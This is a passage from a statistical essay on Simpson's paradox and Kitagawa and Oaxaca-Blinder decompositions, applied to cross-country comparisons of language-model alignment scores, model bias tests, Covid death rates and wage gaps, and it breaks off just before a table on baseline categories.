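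Von Kügelgen and colleagues then measured the two effects. If China had kept its own death rate at each age but had Italy's age mix of patients, its overall death rate would have been 3.3 percentage points higher. With its own age mix and Italy's death rate at each age, its overall rate would have been 0.8 points lower. These changes add up to 2.5 points, while the actual difference between the countries was 2.2. The remaining −0.3 points are the interaction in Kitagawa's three-part formula, with China as the starting point.

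The reversal disappeared in mid-March, when Italy's age-specific rates became worse on average than China's, around the time hospitals in northern Italy were reported to be close to collapse. Both effects then had the same sign, and by late May Italy's total had reached 13.7%. A reversal in alignment scores could also disappear when a developer releases a new model.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also compared 12 populations (11 countries and a cruise ship). The two effects had opposite signs in 64 of the 132 ordered pairs. This suggests that opposing effects are common, though some of these pairs may not be reversals, because a reversal also requires the effect of the age mix to be larger.

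These figures cover only people who tested positive, which is a serious weakness. A country that mainly tests very ill people will find older patients and more deaths. People aged 70 or older made up only 17.5% of Italy's population but a far larger share of its confirmed cases. Surveys can have a similar problem. If graduates are much more willing to answer in one country than in another, unweighted means could show a reversal that does not exist in the populations.

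### Supposed reversals in tests of model bias

Researchers have started to mention Simpson's paradox when they test language models for bias. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small open models to show less gender bias, then checked whether this affected other kinds of bias. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half of the questions are ambiguous, so the correct answer is that there is not enough information. The other half give enough detail to identify the right person.

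Overall accuracy rose for every model and every kind of bias. For questions about physical appearance, though, the rise concealed a decline, as these changes in percentage points show:

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough detail | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.02 | +25.13 | +6.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.34 | +20.25 | +2.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.41 | +8.75 | +3.18 |

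The findings that Paraschou and colleagues describe as an instance of Simpson's paradox are not a true reversal, which would require accuracy to fall on both kinds of question and still rise overall. Accuracy fell on one kind and rose by more on the other, and the overall change is close to a simple average of the two.

The mix of questions hardly changed either, since BBQ has 788 ambiguous and 788 disambiguated questions about physical appearance. Mistral shows a small composition effect because it at first gave usable answers to 757 of the ambiguous questions but only 714 of the disambiguated ones. Without this effect, its overall gain would have been about 7.1 points instead of 6.45.

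The decline is still important. A developer who looked only at the totals would have missed that the training made all three models more likely to stereotype people by their appearance when the facts were unclear. But the totals hid this because changes in different categories cancelled out, and reweighting to a common mix would not remove that cancellation.

*BiasLab* (2026) checked for a reversal and found none. It measured models' bias on six workplace topics in 12 languages, with the same number of runs in each, to see whether the English results accounted for the overall scores. On every topic, the score in each language had the same sign as the overall score, although some pairs of languages differed by as much as 0.84 on a scale from −2 to +2. This check takes little work, and studies that compare countries could run it on education, religion and age.

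### Why the numbers alone cannot settle it

When a comparison reverses after the data are split into subgroups, many people assume that the subgroup result must be right. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, recommends analysing subgroups whenever the paradox is present, because their trends are more likely to describe and predict how individuals behave. On Reddit, for example, the average comment became shorter over time, but comments became longer within each group of users who had joined in the same year. The same assumption appears in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), a test of how well models reason about causes. In one question, a university department admits a smaller fraction of applicants than another overall, but a larger fraction of both science and humanities applicants. A model is marked correct only if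 it rejects the overall comparison as evidence of unfairness.

Pearl argues that no such rule can be right in general. The argument has four steps:

1. Different causal processes can produce exactly the same table of numbers.
2. Under some of these processes, the overall comparison gives the effect of the treatment. Under others, the comparison within categories does.
3. A rule that used only the numbers would give the same answer in both situations, so it would be wrong in one of them.
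4. Choosing between the comparisons therefore requires knowledge from outside the data about what causes what.

Simpson's example of 52 patients illustrates this. If the categories are men and women, the treatment can't have changed anyone's category. It helped both sexes, so it would be absurd to refuse it to a patient whose sex we don't know.

The same numbers could instead describe patients with low and high blood pressure, measured after treatment. Suppose the treated and untreated patients were similar at the start. Only 13 of the 40 treated patients have low blood pressure, compared with 7 of the 12 untreated ones, so the treatment seems to raise blood pressure, which makes recovery less likely. It also helps in some other way, and the two effects cancel out. A patient deciding whether to take it should look at the overall recovery rates, which are 50% either way.

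Sex in the first story is a confounder, a variable that affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Blood pressure in the second is a mediator, a variable through which the treatment has some of its effect. To estimate a treatment's total effect, we should compare people within the categories of a confounder but not within those of a mediator. Sometimes neither the overall comparison nor the within-category one is right, because another confounder is missing from the data.

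The first and third steps of the argument are hard to dispute. The first is a mathematical result about causal diagrams, and Lindley and Novick had already shown in 1981 that identical data can justify opposite decisions. The second step is easier to dispute because it assumes that we want to know the effect of a treatment. Lerman's advice is reasonable for the Reddit data, where the passage of time can't change the year someone joined, but it is less reliable as a general rule.

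### What education and religion are in a comparison of countries

In an alignment comparison, the "treatment" would be living in one country instead of another, and the outcome would be a person's alignment score. Education is mainly a mediator. A country's schools, universities and wealth affect how many of its people graduate, and graduating may affect how much they agree with a model. Religion is similar because people who grow up in Poland are more likely to be religious than people who grow up in Czechia. If we hold either variable fixed, we remove part of the country's effect on its people's views.

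For migrants, however, education and religion can both be confounders because they can affect where people live. Graduates may move to countries with better jobs, and members of religious minorities may leave countries that persecute them. When a variable is a confounder for some people and a mediator for others, neither the overall gap nor the gap within categories equals the effect of living in the country.

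Adjusting for a variable can be right even when it is mainly a mediator, as in the Berkeley admissions case. An applicant's sex can influence the choice of department, and the department affects the chance of admission, so department is a mediator. Most people still think the departmental figures are the right ones, because they want to know whether the university treated men and women differently once they had applied. That question is about the direct effect of sex, excluding any effect through the choice of department. The departmental figures don't explain why women applied to more selective departments.

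Comparing people within education categories can measure a country's direct effect only if no unmeasured variable affects both education and alignment. Parents' social class probably affects both. If it does, graduates in a country where few people go to university may come from unusually privileged families, and comparing them with graduates elsewhere would mix the effect of the country with the effect of family background.

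### Is living in a country a cause?

A more basic objection is that "living in a country" may not be a well-defined cause. It could mean the schools, the language, the television news or the last century of history. Moving to Egypt at five is very different from moving there at forty, and neither is the same as having Egyptian grandparents. Unlike in a drug trial, there is no single intervention whose effect could be measured.

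The Covid-19 study has this problem too. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat age as a mediator between country and death, although moving from China to Italy doesn't change a person's age. In their model, choosing a different country only means drawing patients from a different population. They also accept that borders don't affect the virus itself, so the "direct" effect of a country must come from hospitals, policies and other things they did not measure. Their results are still a useful summary of the figures, but the causal language adds little.

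Researchers who compare alignment scores can avoid the objection by making no causal claim. A has a higher mean than C, and A's graduates score lower than C's graduates. Neither statement depends on what would happen to anyone who moved. I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it requires careful wording. Pearl, in *Lord’s Paradox Revisited*, quotes the psychologist Frederic Lord's description of a researcher who wants to know how groups would have compared without their "preexisting uncontrolled differences". That question is about an imaginary world, and we cannot answer it with a standardised mean unless we add causal assumptions.

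Descriptive claims still depend on the choice of categories, as they did for Westergaard's doctors. Adding variables can reverse a comparison more than once, and all the resulting comparisons could be true of the same people. In an example of Pearl's, students who smoke get higher grades overall than those who don't, but lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again when students are grouped by both age and parental income.

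### Which figure answers which question

Berkeley's figures are a warning that the level of aggregation can change a conclusion, but as Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, explain, they do not show that one level is always better. For A and C, the useful figure depends on what we want to know:

| Question | Figure to use | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which country does the average person agree less with the model today? | Unadjusted mean | 0.672 | **0.644** |
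| In which country do graduates agree less? | Graduates' mean | **0.72** | 0.74 |
| In which country do non-graduates agree less? | Non-graduates' mean | **0.60** | 0.62 |
| In which country do people with the same education agree less, on average? | Mean standardised to 40% graduates | **0.648** | 0.668 |

(The lower score in each row is in bold.)

If we accept agreement with the model as a rough measure of service, the model serves people in C worse today. Adjusting for education would be a mistake for this comparison, because it would show that C would do better with a different population, which doesn't help the non-graduates who live there now. A developer who wants the model to reflect the views of each country's public should start from the unadjusted means.

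The adjusted figures are the right ones for judging whether the model agrees equally with similar people in different countries, and they show A doing worse. They are also better evidence about whether something besides education separates the two countries. The unadjusted ranking puts A ahead, which masks a problem that affects both graduates and non-graduates there.

A's non-graduates agree with the model least, at 0.60, even though they live in the country with the higher mean. They make up 40% of A's population, but a company that used the national ranking to decide where to improve its model would overlook them.

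The ranking of two countries can also depend on which population is averaged. Surveys describe a country's adults, while a company may care more about the people who use its product. Suppose that 70% of the model's users in both countries are graduates, and that users score the same as other people with their level of education. The average user then scores 0.684 in A and 0.704 in C, so C scores higher than A among users even though it scores lower among the public.

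## The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition and its reference group

Kitagawa's formulas require a mean score for every category of people in both countries, and with many variables the categories soon become too small to estimate one. Wightman and colleagues had 15 socio-demographic variables for their European respondents. Even if each variable had only two values, they would define 32,768 categories, far more than the number of respondents in a typical country.

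Regression avoids this problem by assuming that the differences associated with each characteristic can be added together. The researcher no longer needs a separate mean for, say, religious graduates under 40. The regression gives one number for having a degree, another for being religious and another for being under 40, and a person's predicted score is a starting value plus whichever of these numbers apply. Fifteen yes-or-no variables therefore require only 16 numbers per country. However, a degree must then be associated with the same difference in alignment for religious and secular people, unless the researcher adds a separate term for the combination.

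In Europe, an additive model seems a tolerable approximation. Wightman and colleagues compared additive regressions with boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method that can pick up combinations of variables. For nine of their ten language models, the trees did not predict individual alignment scores much better.

### Wage gaps and the price of schooling

The method comes from labour economics. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a way to find out how much of the gap between men's and women's average wages came from differences in schooling, experience and other recorded characteristics.

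*Identifying and measuring economic discrimination*, a guide from the labour economics institute IZA, gives an example in which employers pay men $2 for each year of schooling and women $1. Men average 14 years of schooling and women 12, so men earn $28 and women $12, a gap of $16. The two-year difference in schooling is worth $2 at the women's rate, so it accounts for $2 of the gap and the difference in rates accounts for the other $14. At the men's rate, the same two years are worth $4, which leaves $12 for the difference in rates.

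In an alignment study, two countries replace men and women as the groups, and the alignment score replaces the wage as the outcome. The coefficient on a degree is then the difference in alignment score between people with and without a degree when their other recorded characteristics are the same.

### Two regressions and one subtraction

First, the researcher fits a separate regression to the respondents of each country $c$:

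$$A_i = \alpha_c + \sum_j \beta_{cj}\,x_{ij} + e_i.$$

Here $A_i$ is person $i$'s alignment score, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the person has characteristic $j$ and 0 otherwise. The intercept $\alpha_c$ is the predicted score of someone with none of the listed characteristics, the coefficient $\beta_{cj}$ is the difference in predicted score associated with characteristic $j$, and $e_i$ is the prediction error.

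Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting such an equation, makes the errors average zero when there is an intercept. The country's mean score is therefore exactly

$$\bar{A}_c = \alpha_c + \sum_j \beta_{cj}\,\bar{x}_{cj},$$

where $\bar{x}_{cj}$ is the share of the country's people who have characteristic $j$. If the mean uses survey weights, the regression must use them too.

The last step is the same trick as in Kitagawa's method. We take the mean that B's people would have at A's coefficients, then add it to the gap and subtract it again:

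$$\bar{A}_a - \bar{A}_b = \underbrace{\sum_j (\bar{x}_{aj} - \bar{x}_{bj})\,\beta_{aj}}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_a - \alpha_b) + \sum_j \bar{x}_{bj}\,(\beta_{aj} - \beta_{bj})}_{\text{unexplained}}.$$

The explained component is the composition effect, estimated by regression. The unexplained component is the remainder. It contains differences in coefficients and, as *Decomposing mental health inequities* (2026) points out in an application to British health data, the contribution of unobserved factors. IZA warns that differences in unobserved characteristics, or a regression of the wrong form, could also produce the unexplained part of a wage gap, which economists have often read as discrimination. The same caution applies to reading the unexplained part of an alignment gap as a model's bias against a country.

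With a single yes-or-no variable, the formula reduces to Kitagawa's. If the only characteristic is having a degree, the intercept is the non-graduates' mean score, and the coefficient is the graduates' mean minus the non-graduates' mean. In the first example of countries A and B, where 60% and 20% of people were graduates, A's graduates scored 0.10 higher on average than its non-graduates. The explained component at A's coefficients is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040, and the unexplained component is (0.62 − 0.58) + 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.036. Kitagawa's formula gave the same figures with A's scores and B's mix.

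The two methods can also agree when there are several variables. In the table that divided A and B by both education and religiosity, each of the four category scores is 0.56, plus 0.08 for a degree and 0.10 for being secular. Graduates make up 60% of A and 20% of B, and secular people make up 72% of A and 28% of B. The explained component is 0.40 × 0.08 + 0.44 × 0.10 = 0.076, which is the whole gap, as it was when we compared the four categories one by one.

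If the scores did not follow an additive rule, the regression could give a different result from the category means. A researcher can make the two agree again by including an indicator for every combination of characteristics. Wang and colleagues note that the explained component would then correspond closely to Kitagawa's composition effect. But these indicators bring back the thousands of small categories that regression was supposed to avoid. Oaxaca and Sierminska conclude that the two approaches coincide only in special circumstances.

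### Whose coefficients to use

We could equally well have used the mean that A's people would have at B's coefficients. The split is then

$$\bar{A}_a - \bar{A}_b = \underbrace{\sum_j (\bar{x}_{aj} - \bar{x}_{bj})\,\beta_{bj}}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_a - \alpha_b) + \sum_j \bar{x}_{aj}\,(\beta_{aj} - \beta_{bj})}_{\text{unexplained}}.$$

Here, the reference group is the country whose coefficients multiply the differences in mix. Usage varies, and IZA applies the term to the group whose average characteristics stay fixed in the unexplained component. Its "men as the reference group" therefore means that women's coefficients multiply the differences in characteristics. If a paper names its reference group without saying whose coefficients it used, readers may assume the wrong ones.

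The two explained components differ by $\sum_j (\bar{x}_{aj} - \bar{x}_{bj})(\beta_{aj} - \beta_{bj})$, which is the regression version of Kitagawa's interaction term. Economists call this dependence on the reference group the index number problem. It was harmless in the first example, where A's larger share of graduates accounted for more than half of its lead with either group as the reference.

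### A gap whose two parts both change sign

Now keep the shares of graduates in A and B but give the two countries new scores:

| | Share of graduates | Graduates' mean score | Non-graduates' mean score | Country mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.636 |
| Country B | 20% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.632 |

The gap is only 0.004. Graduates agree with the model more than non-graduates do in A, by 0.06, but they agree with it less in B, by 0.04. The explained component is therefore 0.4 × 0.06 = +0.024 at A's coefficients and 0.4 × (−0.04) = −0.016 at B's. The unexplained component makes up the difference each time:

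| Reference group | Explained | Unexplained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (A's coefficients) | +0.024 | −0.020 | +0.004 |
| B (B's coefficients) | −0.016 | +0.020 | +0.004 |

A researcher who used only A's coefficients would report that A leads because it has more graduates, and that people with the same education agree with the model less in A than in B. A researcher who used only B's coefficients on the same data would report the opposite on both points, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly.

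Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different changes. A's mean would fall by 0.024 if it had B's share of graduates, and B's mean would fall by 0.016 if it had A's share. More graduates go with a higher average in one country and a lower average in the other, so there is no single effect of having more graduates for the decomposition to estimate.

The unexplained component changes sign for a related reason. A's graduates lead B's by 0.06, but its non-graduates trail B's by 0.04. These differences cancel out in a population with 40% graduates. B has a smaller share of graduates than that and A has a larger one, so the average difference is negative with B's mix and positive with A's.

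If people in one country always have higher predicted scores than people with the same characteristics in the other, the unexplained component has the same sign for every mix of characteristics. The explained component needs a separate check because it depends on how scores vary within each country.

### Intensive-care patients and American workers

Economists have known since Oaxaca's original paper that the numbers depend on the reference group. It is less clear whether this often changes the conclusions. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on intensive-care records by decomposing the difference between men's and women's in-hospital death rates.

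Their data covered 3,429 patients with complete records of age, type of unit, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output. From these they made 139 subsets like those different analysts might have had. Some were limited to a certain range of ages or heart rates, and 100 were random draws of 50% or 30% of the patients. In each subset they ran the decomposition in both directions with five types of model. The most complex was TabPFN, a neural network with 25 million parameters, pretrained to make predictions from tables of data.

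The table shows how many of the 139 subsets had a component whose sign depended on the reference group:

| Model | Either component | Explained | Unexplained | Either, significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 11 | 17 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 9 | 21 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 42 | 49 | 17 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 62 | 33 | 47 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 33 | 56 | 19 |

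The sign changed in 19% of subsets with linear regression and in 55% with TabPFN. In the last column, Quintero and colleagues counted a flip as significant if at least one of the two estimates differed significantly from zero, even if the other was too uncertain to determine its true sign.

Their main example, a comparison of 816 patients with moderately raised heart rates, has this weakness. Men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With the women's coefficients, the explained component was +2.1 points, with a standard error of 0.7. This suggests that men arrived in a more dangerous condition, and a doctor might look for causes before admission. With the men's coefficients, it was −0.7 points, which suggests that men's condition on arrival slightly favoured them. But its standard error was 1.1 points, so the true value could easily be zero or positive.

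Based on the published coefficients, age accounts for roughly half of the 2.8-point difference between the two explained components. Men in this subset were on average 3.9 years older than women, and the death rate rose with age by about 0.4 points per year among women but hardly changed with age among men. Temperature accounts for about a third of the difference. Men's temperatures were slightly higher on average, and a higher temperature went with a lower death rate among men but not among women.

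The more flexible models did not reproduce this flip. With the neural network, XGBoost and TabPFN, the explained component for the same 816 patients was positive in both directions, although its size still varied a great deal. For the neural network it was 0.1 points at the women's coefficients and 5.3 at the men's. (These models have no coefficients in the strict sense, so this means a model fitted only to women or only to men.)

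The counts for the 139 subsets are best read as a measure of instability in one dataset, because most of the subsets are random samples of the same patients. They overlap heavily and are far from 139 independent tests. More complex models also do not always do worse. Quintero and colleagues also decomposed differences in income between groups of American workers, such as men and women in the same state. At least one component changed sign in 35 of 217 comparisons with linear regression and in 29 with boosted trees. When the outcome was having health insurance, at least one component changed sign in 60 of 183 comparisons with linear regression.

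Sampling error can't be the whole explanation, though. Quintero and colleagues constructed an example in which the exact relationship is known in both populations. Group H has an average body mass index of 25, and each additional unit is associated with a 1.0-unit increase in blood pressure. Group K has an average of 27, and the increase is 1.4 units. Group H's mean blood pressure is 2.4 units lower than group K's. Its lower body mass index explains 2.0 units of the gap using H's coefficients and 2.8 using K's. The unexplained component is therefore −0.4 with H's coefficients and +0.4 with K's, so the remaining factors seem to lower H's blood pressure in the first case and raise it in the second. Collecting more data would not resolve this, because the example has no sampling error.

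### Why half of all possible regressions flip

Quintero and colleagues also asked what proportion of all possible coefficients would lead to a flip. They rescaled every variable so that its mean was 0 in one group and 1 in the other, which makes the explained component the sum of the reference group's coefficients. They let each coefficient take any value between −M and M, for any positive M, and weighted all values equally.

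Under these assumptions, the explained component changes sign in exactly half of the cases. The sum of each group's coefficients is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the two sums are independent, so they have opposite signs half the time. The unexplained component changes sign in more than 40% of cases with a modest number of variables, and the proportion approaches one half as that number grows.

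These results prove that flips are not confined to a few contrived cases, but they do not predict how often flips will happen in practice, because real coefficients are not independent draws. A characteristic that raises the risk of death for men will usually raise it for women too. This is probably why the explained component flipped in only 11 of the 139 hospital subsets (8%) under linear regression, and Quintero and colleagues make the same point about their theory. If graduates agree with a model more than non-graduates do in nearly every European country, flips in alignment data should also occur much less than half the time.

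However, the explained component can change sign with the choice of reference country even when each coefficient has the same sign in both countries, so checking the coefficients' signs is not enough. Quintero and colleagues write that some coefficients must change sign for the explained component to flip, but this is true only when there is a single variable. Suppose A has 20 percentage points more graduates than B and also 20 points more religious people. In A, a degree adds 0.06 to the score and being religious subtracts 0.04. In B, a degree adds 0.04 and being religious subtracts 0.06. The explained component is 0.2 × 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.04 = +0.004 at A's coefficients and −0.004 at B's. Such flips are most likely when the effects of the differences in composition nearly cancel.

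Quintero and colleagues recommend that analysts always report the results for both reference groups. They found published studies of health and wages that reported only one, without giving a reason. Reporting both takes little extra work, since the two regressions stay the same and only the final multiplication changes. For alignment scores, there is no obvious reason to prefer one country's coefficients, so an abstract should not present a result that holds for only one reference group as a finding about composition.

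### Pooled references

Many economists have tried to avoid the choice by combining the two groups' coefficients. In the 1980s Reimers proposed a simple average, and Cotton proposed weighting each group's coefficients by its share of the population. Neumark proposed a single regression on everyone, without a variable for group membership. In *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions*, Słoczyński (2018) reverses Cotton's weights, so that the smaller group's coefficients count for more.

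The weights are reversed because A's coefficients predict how B's people would score in A, so their weight should depend on how many people B has. With these weights, the unexplained component equals the average difference between similar people in the two countries, taken over the combined population. This is the same as standardising both countries to their combined mix.

Suppose that A has nine times as many people as B. With the scores from the sign-flip example, the proposals give the following results:

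| Reference coefficients | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average (Reimers) | +0.004 | 0.000 |
| 90% A's, 10% B's (Cotton) | +0.020 | −0.016 |
| One regression on everyone (Neumark) | +0.020 | −0.016 |
| 10% A's, 90% B's (Słoczyński) | −0.012 | +0.016 |

A pooled reference therefore replaces one arbitrary choice with another, as Quintero and colleagues argue. In this example, it doesn't even settle the sign of the unexplained component, which also depends on which country is larger. If B were the larger country, Słoczyński's version would give −0.016 instead of +0.016.

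The original argument for pooling also does not carry over to alignment scores. Neumark wanted to estimate the wages everyone would receive if employers stopped discriminating, and he had an economic model of how employers behave. There is no comparable theory of how people in two countries would score if the differences between them disappeared.

Another drawback of Neumark's version is that other variables can stand in for group membership, because the regression has no variable for it. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, use the example of long hair. If women have longer hair than men and lower wages, hair length will seem to explain part of the wage gap, even if it has no relation to wages among men or among women. In a comparison of countries, the language of the interview could seem to explain most of the gap in the same way.

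Adding a variable for group membership solves that problem. In this very common version, a researcher runs one regression on everyone, with demographics and a country indicator, and reads the indicator's coefficient as the adjusted gap. Słoczyński shows that this coefficient is also a weighted average of the two one-sided answers, with most of the weight on the gap averaged over the smaller group. In data on American kindergartens, where about 14% of the children were black, the adjusted gap in autumn mathematics scores was 0.068. The gap was 0.051 when averaged over the black children's characteristics and 0.123, more than twice as large, when averaged over the other children's.

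### Averaging the two directions

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are another way to avoid choosing a reference group. They divide a total among contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. Here there are only two orders, changing the mix first or changing the scores first, so the method averages the two explained components and the two unexplained ones. With one categorical variable, this gives Kitagawa's symmetric formula.

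The average works well when both directions agree, as in the first example. In the sign-flip example, it gives an explained component of +0.004 and an unexplained component of zero, even though the countries' graduates differ by 0.06 and their non-graduates by 0.04, in opposite directions. A reader who saw only the averaged components would wrongly conclude that people with the same education score the same in both countries and that composition accounts for the whole gap.

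Quintero and colleagues object to averaging because a small average can come from two small numbers or from two large ones with opposite signs. The symmetric version can still be the headline figure, but their objection rules out publishing it alone. When the signs disagree, the two one-sided results and the gaps for particular kinds of people are more informative than any average.

### Curved relationships and people without counterparts

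The method does not depend on straight-line regression. Let $\hat{M}_a(x)$ be any prediction of the score of a person with characteristics $x$, fitted to A's respondents. With A as the reference group, the general version is

$$\bar{A}_a - \bar{A}_b = \underbrace{\bar{A}_a - \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b} \hat{M}_a(x_i)}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b} \hat{M}_a(x_i) - \bar{A}_b}_{\text{unexplained}},$$

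where $n_b$ is the number of B's respondents. The researcher predicts how each of them would score in A and averages the predictions. Researchers often use this approach for yes-or-no outcomes. Lam, Jamieson and Mittinty (2021), in *Black Lives Matter*, for example, used a nonlinear version to compare rates of oral cancer screening between black and other Americans. With a curved relationship it is important to average the predictions over individuals, because the prediction for an average person is generally not the average prediction.

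Alignment scores lie between 0 and 1, so a linear regression could predict values outside that range, but this is rarely a problem when group means lie between about 0.5 and 0.8. A better reason to use a flexible model is that alignment may vary nonlinearly with age, or that combinations of characteristics may matter more in some countries than in others.

We cannot learn how a certain kind of person scores in A, whatever model we use, if A's sample contains nobody like that. Suppose the sample includes religious graduates, religious non-graduates and secular graduates, but no secular non-graduates. A linear regression will still predict a score for secular non-graduates by adding up coefficients estimated from the other people, and nothing in the output shows that this is an extrapolation. Flexible models can be even less accurate here because their predictions aren't constrained to be linear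 outside the data.

The researcher could instead drop people who have no close counterparts, but the decomposition then describes only part of each population, and Flachaire and Picard note that the results can depend heavily on the chosen cutoff. Another option is a more flexible form of Neumark's reference, which averages the two countries' scores for each kind of person, weighted by how many such people each country has. If nearly all secular non-graduates live in B, the reference is close to B's score for them, and the researcher needs no extrapolation. However, the unexplained component tends to shrink where the two populations differ most, because people without counterparts are compared mainly with themselves.

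### Doubly robust estimates

Recent work combines two ways of estimating the missing mean. One predicts scores with a regression. The other reweights B's respondents to resemble A's, using the estimated probability $\hat{e}(x)$ that a person with characteristics $x$ comes from A and not from B. For the unexplained component with B as the reference group, Flachaire and Picard give the formula

$$\hat{U} = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_i \left(A_i - \hat{M}_b(x_i)\right)\frac{D_i - \hat{e}(x_i)}{1 - \hat{e}(x_i)},$$

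where $D_i$ is 1 for A's respondents and 0 for B's, and $\hat{M}_b$ is a prediction fitted to B's respondents.

For each of A's respondents the fraction equals 1, so the formula adds up how far they score above the prediction for similar people in B. For B's respondents the fraction is negative, and larger in size for those who resemble A's population. Their terms subtract any systematic error the regression makes for such people. The estimate is "doubly robust" because it approaches the right answer in large samples if either the regression or the probabilities are correct.

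Machine-learning methods can estimate the regression and the probabilities. To prevent overfitting, the researcher fits them on one part of the sample and applies them to the rest, which is called cross-fitting. When the groups overlap poorly, a few respondents can still dominate the result. If 99% of people with a B respondent's characteristics belong to A, that respondent's weight is 0.99/0.01 = 99.

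How much the choice of method and reference group matters depends on the data. Flachaire and Picard decomposed the wage gap between native and foreign-born Hispanic workers in a sample of 712 people in Chicago. With the foreign-born workers' coefficients as the reference, the unexplained part of the 0.143 gap in log wages was 0.066 with ordinary regression and 0.116 with the doubly robust machine-learning estimate, which had a standard error of 0.078. In a sample of 29,217 American men and women, however, every method and reference group they tried gave an unexplained component between 0.259 and 0.291. Like the larger study, surveys of values have mostly categorical variables, but a pair of countries in the European Social Survey has only around 3,300 respondents.

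Better estimates reduce the error in a counterfactual mean, but the researcher still has to choose a reference group, and that choice determines which counterfactual mean to estimate. In the sign-flip example, we knew all four category scores exactly, and the two directions still disagreed. Some machine-learning tools also introduce new errors. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* shows that standard techniques for breaking a complex model into simpler pieces can count a difference in population mix as a difference between similar people.

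### No published use on alignment scores

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to value alignment scores. Wightman and colleagues come closest. They reweighted countries to a common population and fitted regressions to all respondents together, with and without country as a variable. In their main analysis, they did not use separate regressions for each country to split the gap between two countries into explained and unexplained components.

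Their data would allow it, and they have published their code. An analyst could compare all 30 countries at once with a version of the decomposition for more than two groups, such as *mKBO*.

A result from Wightman and colleagues suggests that the choice of reference group might not matter much in Europe. When they let the relationship between demographics and alignment vary by country, their predictions of individual scores improved only moderately, so they infer that the demographic patterns are largely the same across the continent. If so, most pairs of countries should have similar coefficients, and using either country as the reference should give similar answers. But this result is an average over 30 countries, and a particular pair could still differ enough to reverse the sign of a small explained component, especially if one country has both more graduates and more religious people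 than the other.

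## Whether a gap can be traced to particular demographic variables

Readers who learn that composition accounts for part of an alignment gap usually ask which variable is responsible. A researcher might answer that the gap between A and B "is driven by education". For that to be true, education must account for a definite share of the gap that doesn't depend on how the researcher coded education or which other variables were in the regression. Education also can't be a proxy for something the survey didn't measure. And "driven by" implies that the gap would change if education did.

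To support a claim that a gap comes from particular demographic variables, researchers usually use a detailed Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which divides the explained and unexplained components of the gap into a share for each variable.

### Shares of the explained component

The explained component is a sum with one term per variable, so each variable's contribution is simply its term. In the version of A and B that divides people by both education and religiosity, education's term is 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.032 and religiosity's is 0.44 × 0.10 = 0.044. Education therefore accounts for 42% of the gap and religiosity for 58%.

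This part of the method is sound. For a given reference group and list of variables, the contributions always add up to the explained component. A regression has to leave out one category of each variable as a baseline, such as "no religion", and measure the other categories against it. Oaxaca and Ransom (1999) showed in *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions* that this choice does not change a variable's contribution to the explained component.

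That guarantee covers the variable as a whole but not its separate categories. *A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Yun, 2003) gives a numerical example in which a variable with three categories always contributes −0.12 to the explained component, but the third category contributes −0.06, −0.09 or zero, depending on the baseline. A decomposition can therefore give a well-defined contribution for religion without giving one for being Orthodox.

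Quintero and colleagues found that switching the reference group can reverse the sign of the total, and the same can happen to a single variable's contribution.

### The baseline category

The unexplained component also looks like a sum over variables, and many researchers divide it up too. They read education's term as the part of the gap that arises because education is related to the outcome differently in the two groups. In this component, though, the choice of baseline does change the size of that term.

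In the first version of A and B, where education was the only variable, graduates score 0.10 higher than non-graduates in A and 0.12 higher in B. With B's coefficients as the reference and A's mix as the weight, the unexplained component is 0.028. If non-graduates are the baseline, education contributes 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.12) = −0.012 and the difference between the intercepts contributes 0.040. If graduates are the baseline, the coefficient for not having a degree is −0.10 in A and −0.12 in B. Since 40% of people in A lack a degree, education then contributes 0.4 × 0.02 = +0.008 and the difference between the intercepts contributes 0.020.

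Education's contribution changed sign because the researcher coded non-graduates as 1 instead of graduates, which made graduates the baseline category. The difference between the intercepts is the gap between the two countries' people in the baseline category, which is 0.04 for non-graduates and 0.02 for graduates. Education's contribution is 0.028 minus that gap.

The effect can be much larger with more categories. In Yun's example, the unexplained component is 0.27, and the three-category variable contributes +0.47, +0.57 or −0.53 to it. In *Decompositions*, a review of these methods, Popli (2022) makes an exception for regressions with a single yes-or-no variable. That exception seems to be a mistake, since education in A and B is such a variable. Yun also states that the problem arises in that case.

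Variables measured on a scale have the same problem because their zero point is arbitrary. Suppose each extra year of age lowers the score by 0.001 in A and by 0.002 in B, and A's average age is 48. Age then contributes 48 × 0.001 = +0.048 to the unexplained component if the researcher counts from birth, but only +0.030 if counting from 18. Yun concedes that such variables have no general solution, because the possible zero points are endless, and recommends following the customs of the field.

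For categories, Yun proposes using every category as the baseline in turn and averaging the results. This needs only one regression per country, because subtracting the average of a variable's coefficients from each of them has the same effect. Gardeazabal and Ugidos, in *More on Identification on Detailed Wage Decompositions*, offer another solution of this kind. Some economists had instead weighted the categories by how common they are. The table compares the results for A and B:

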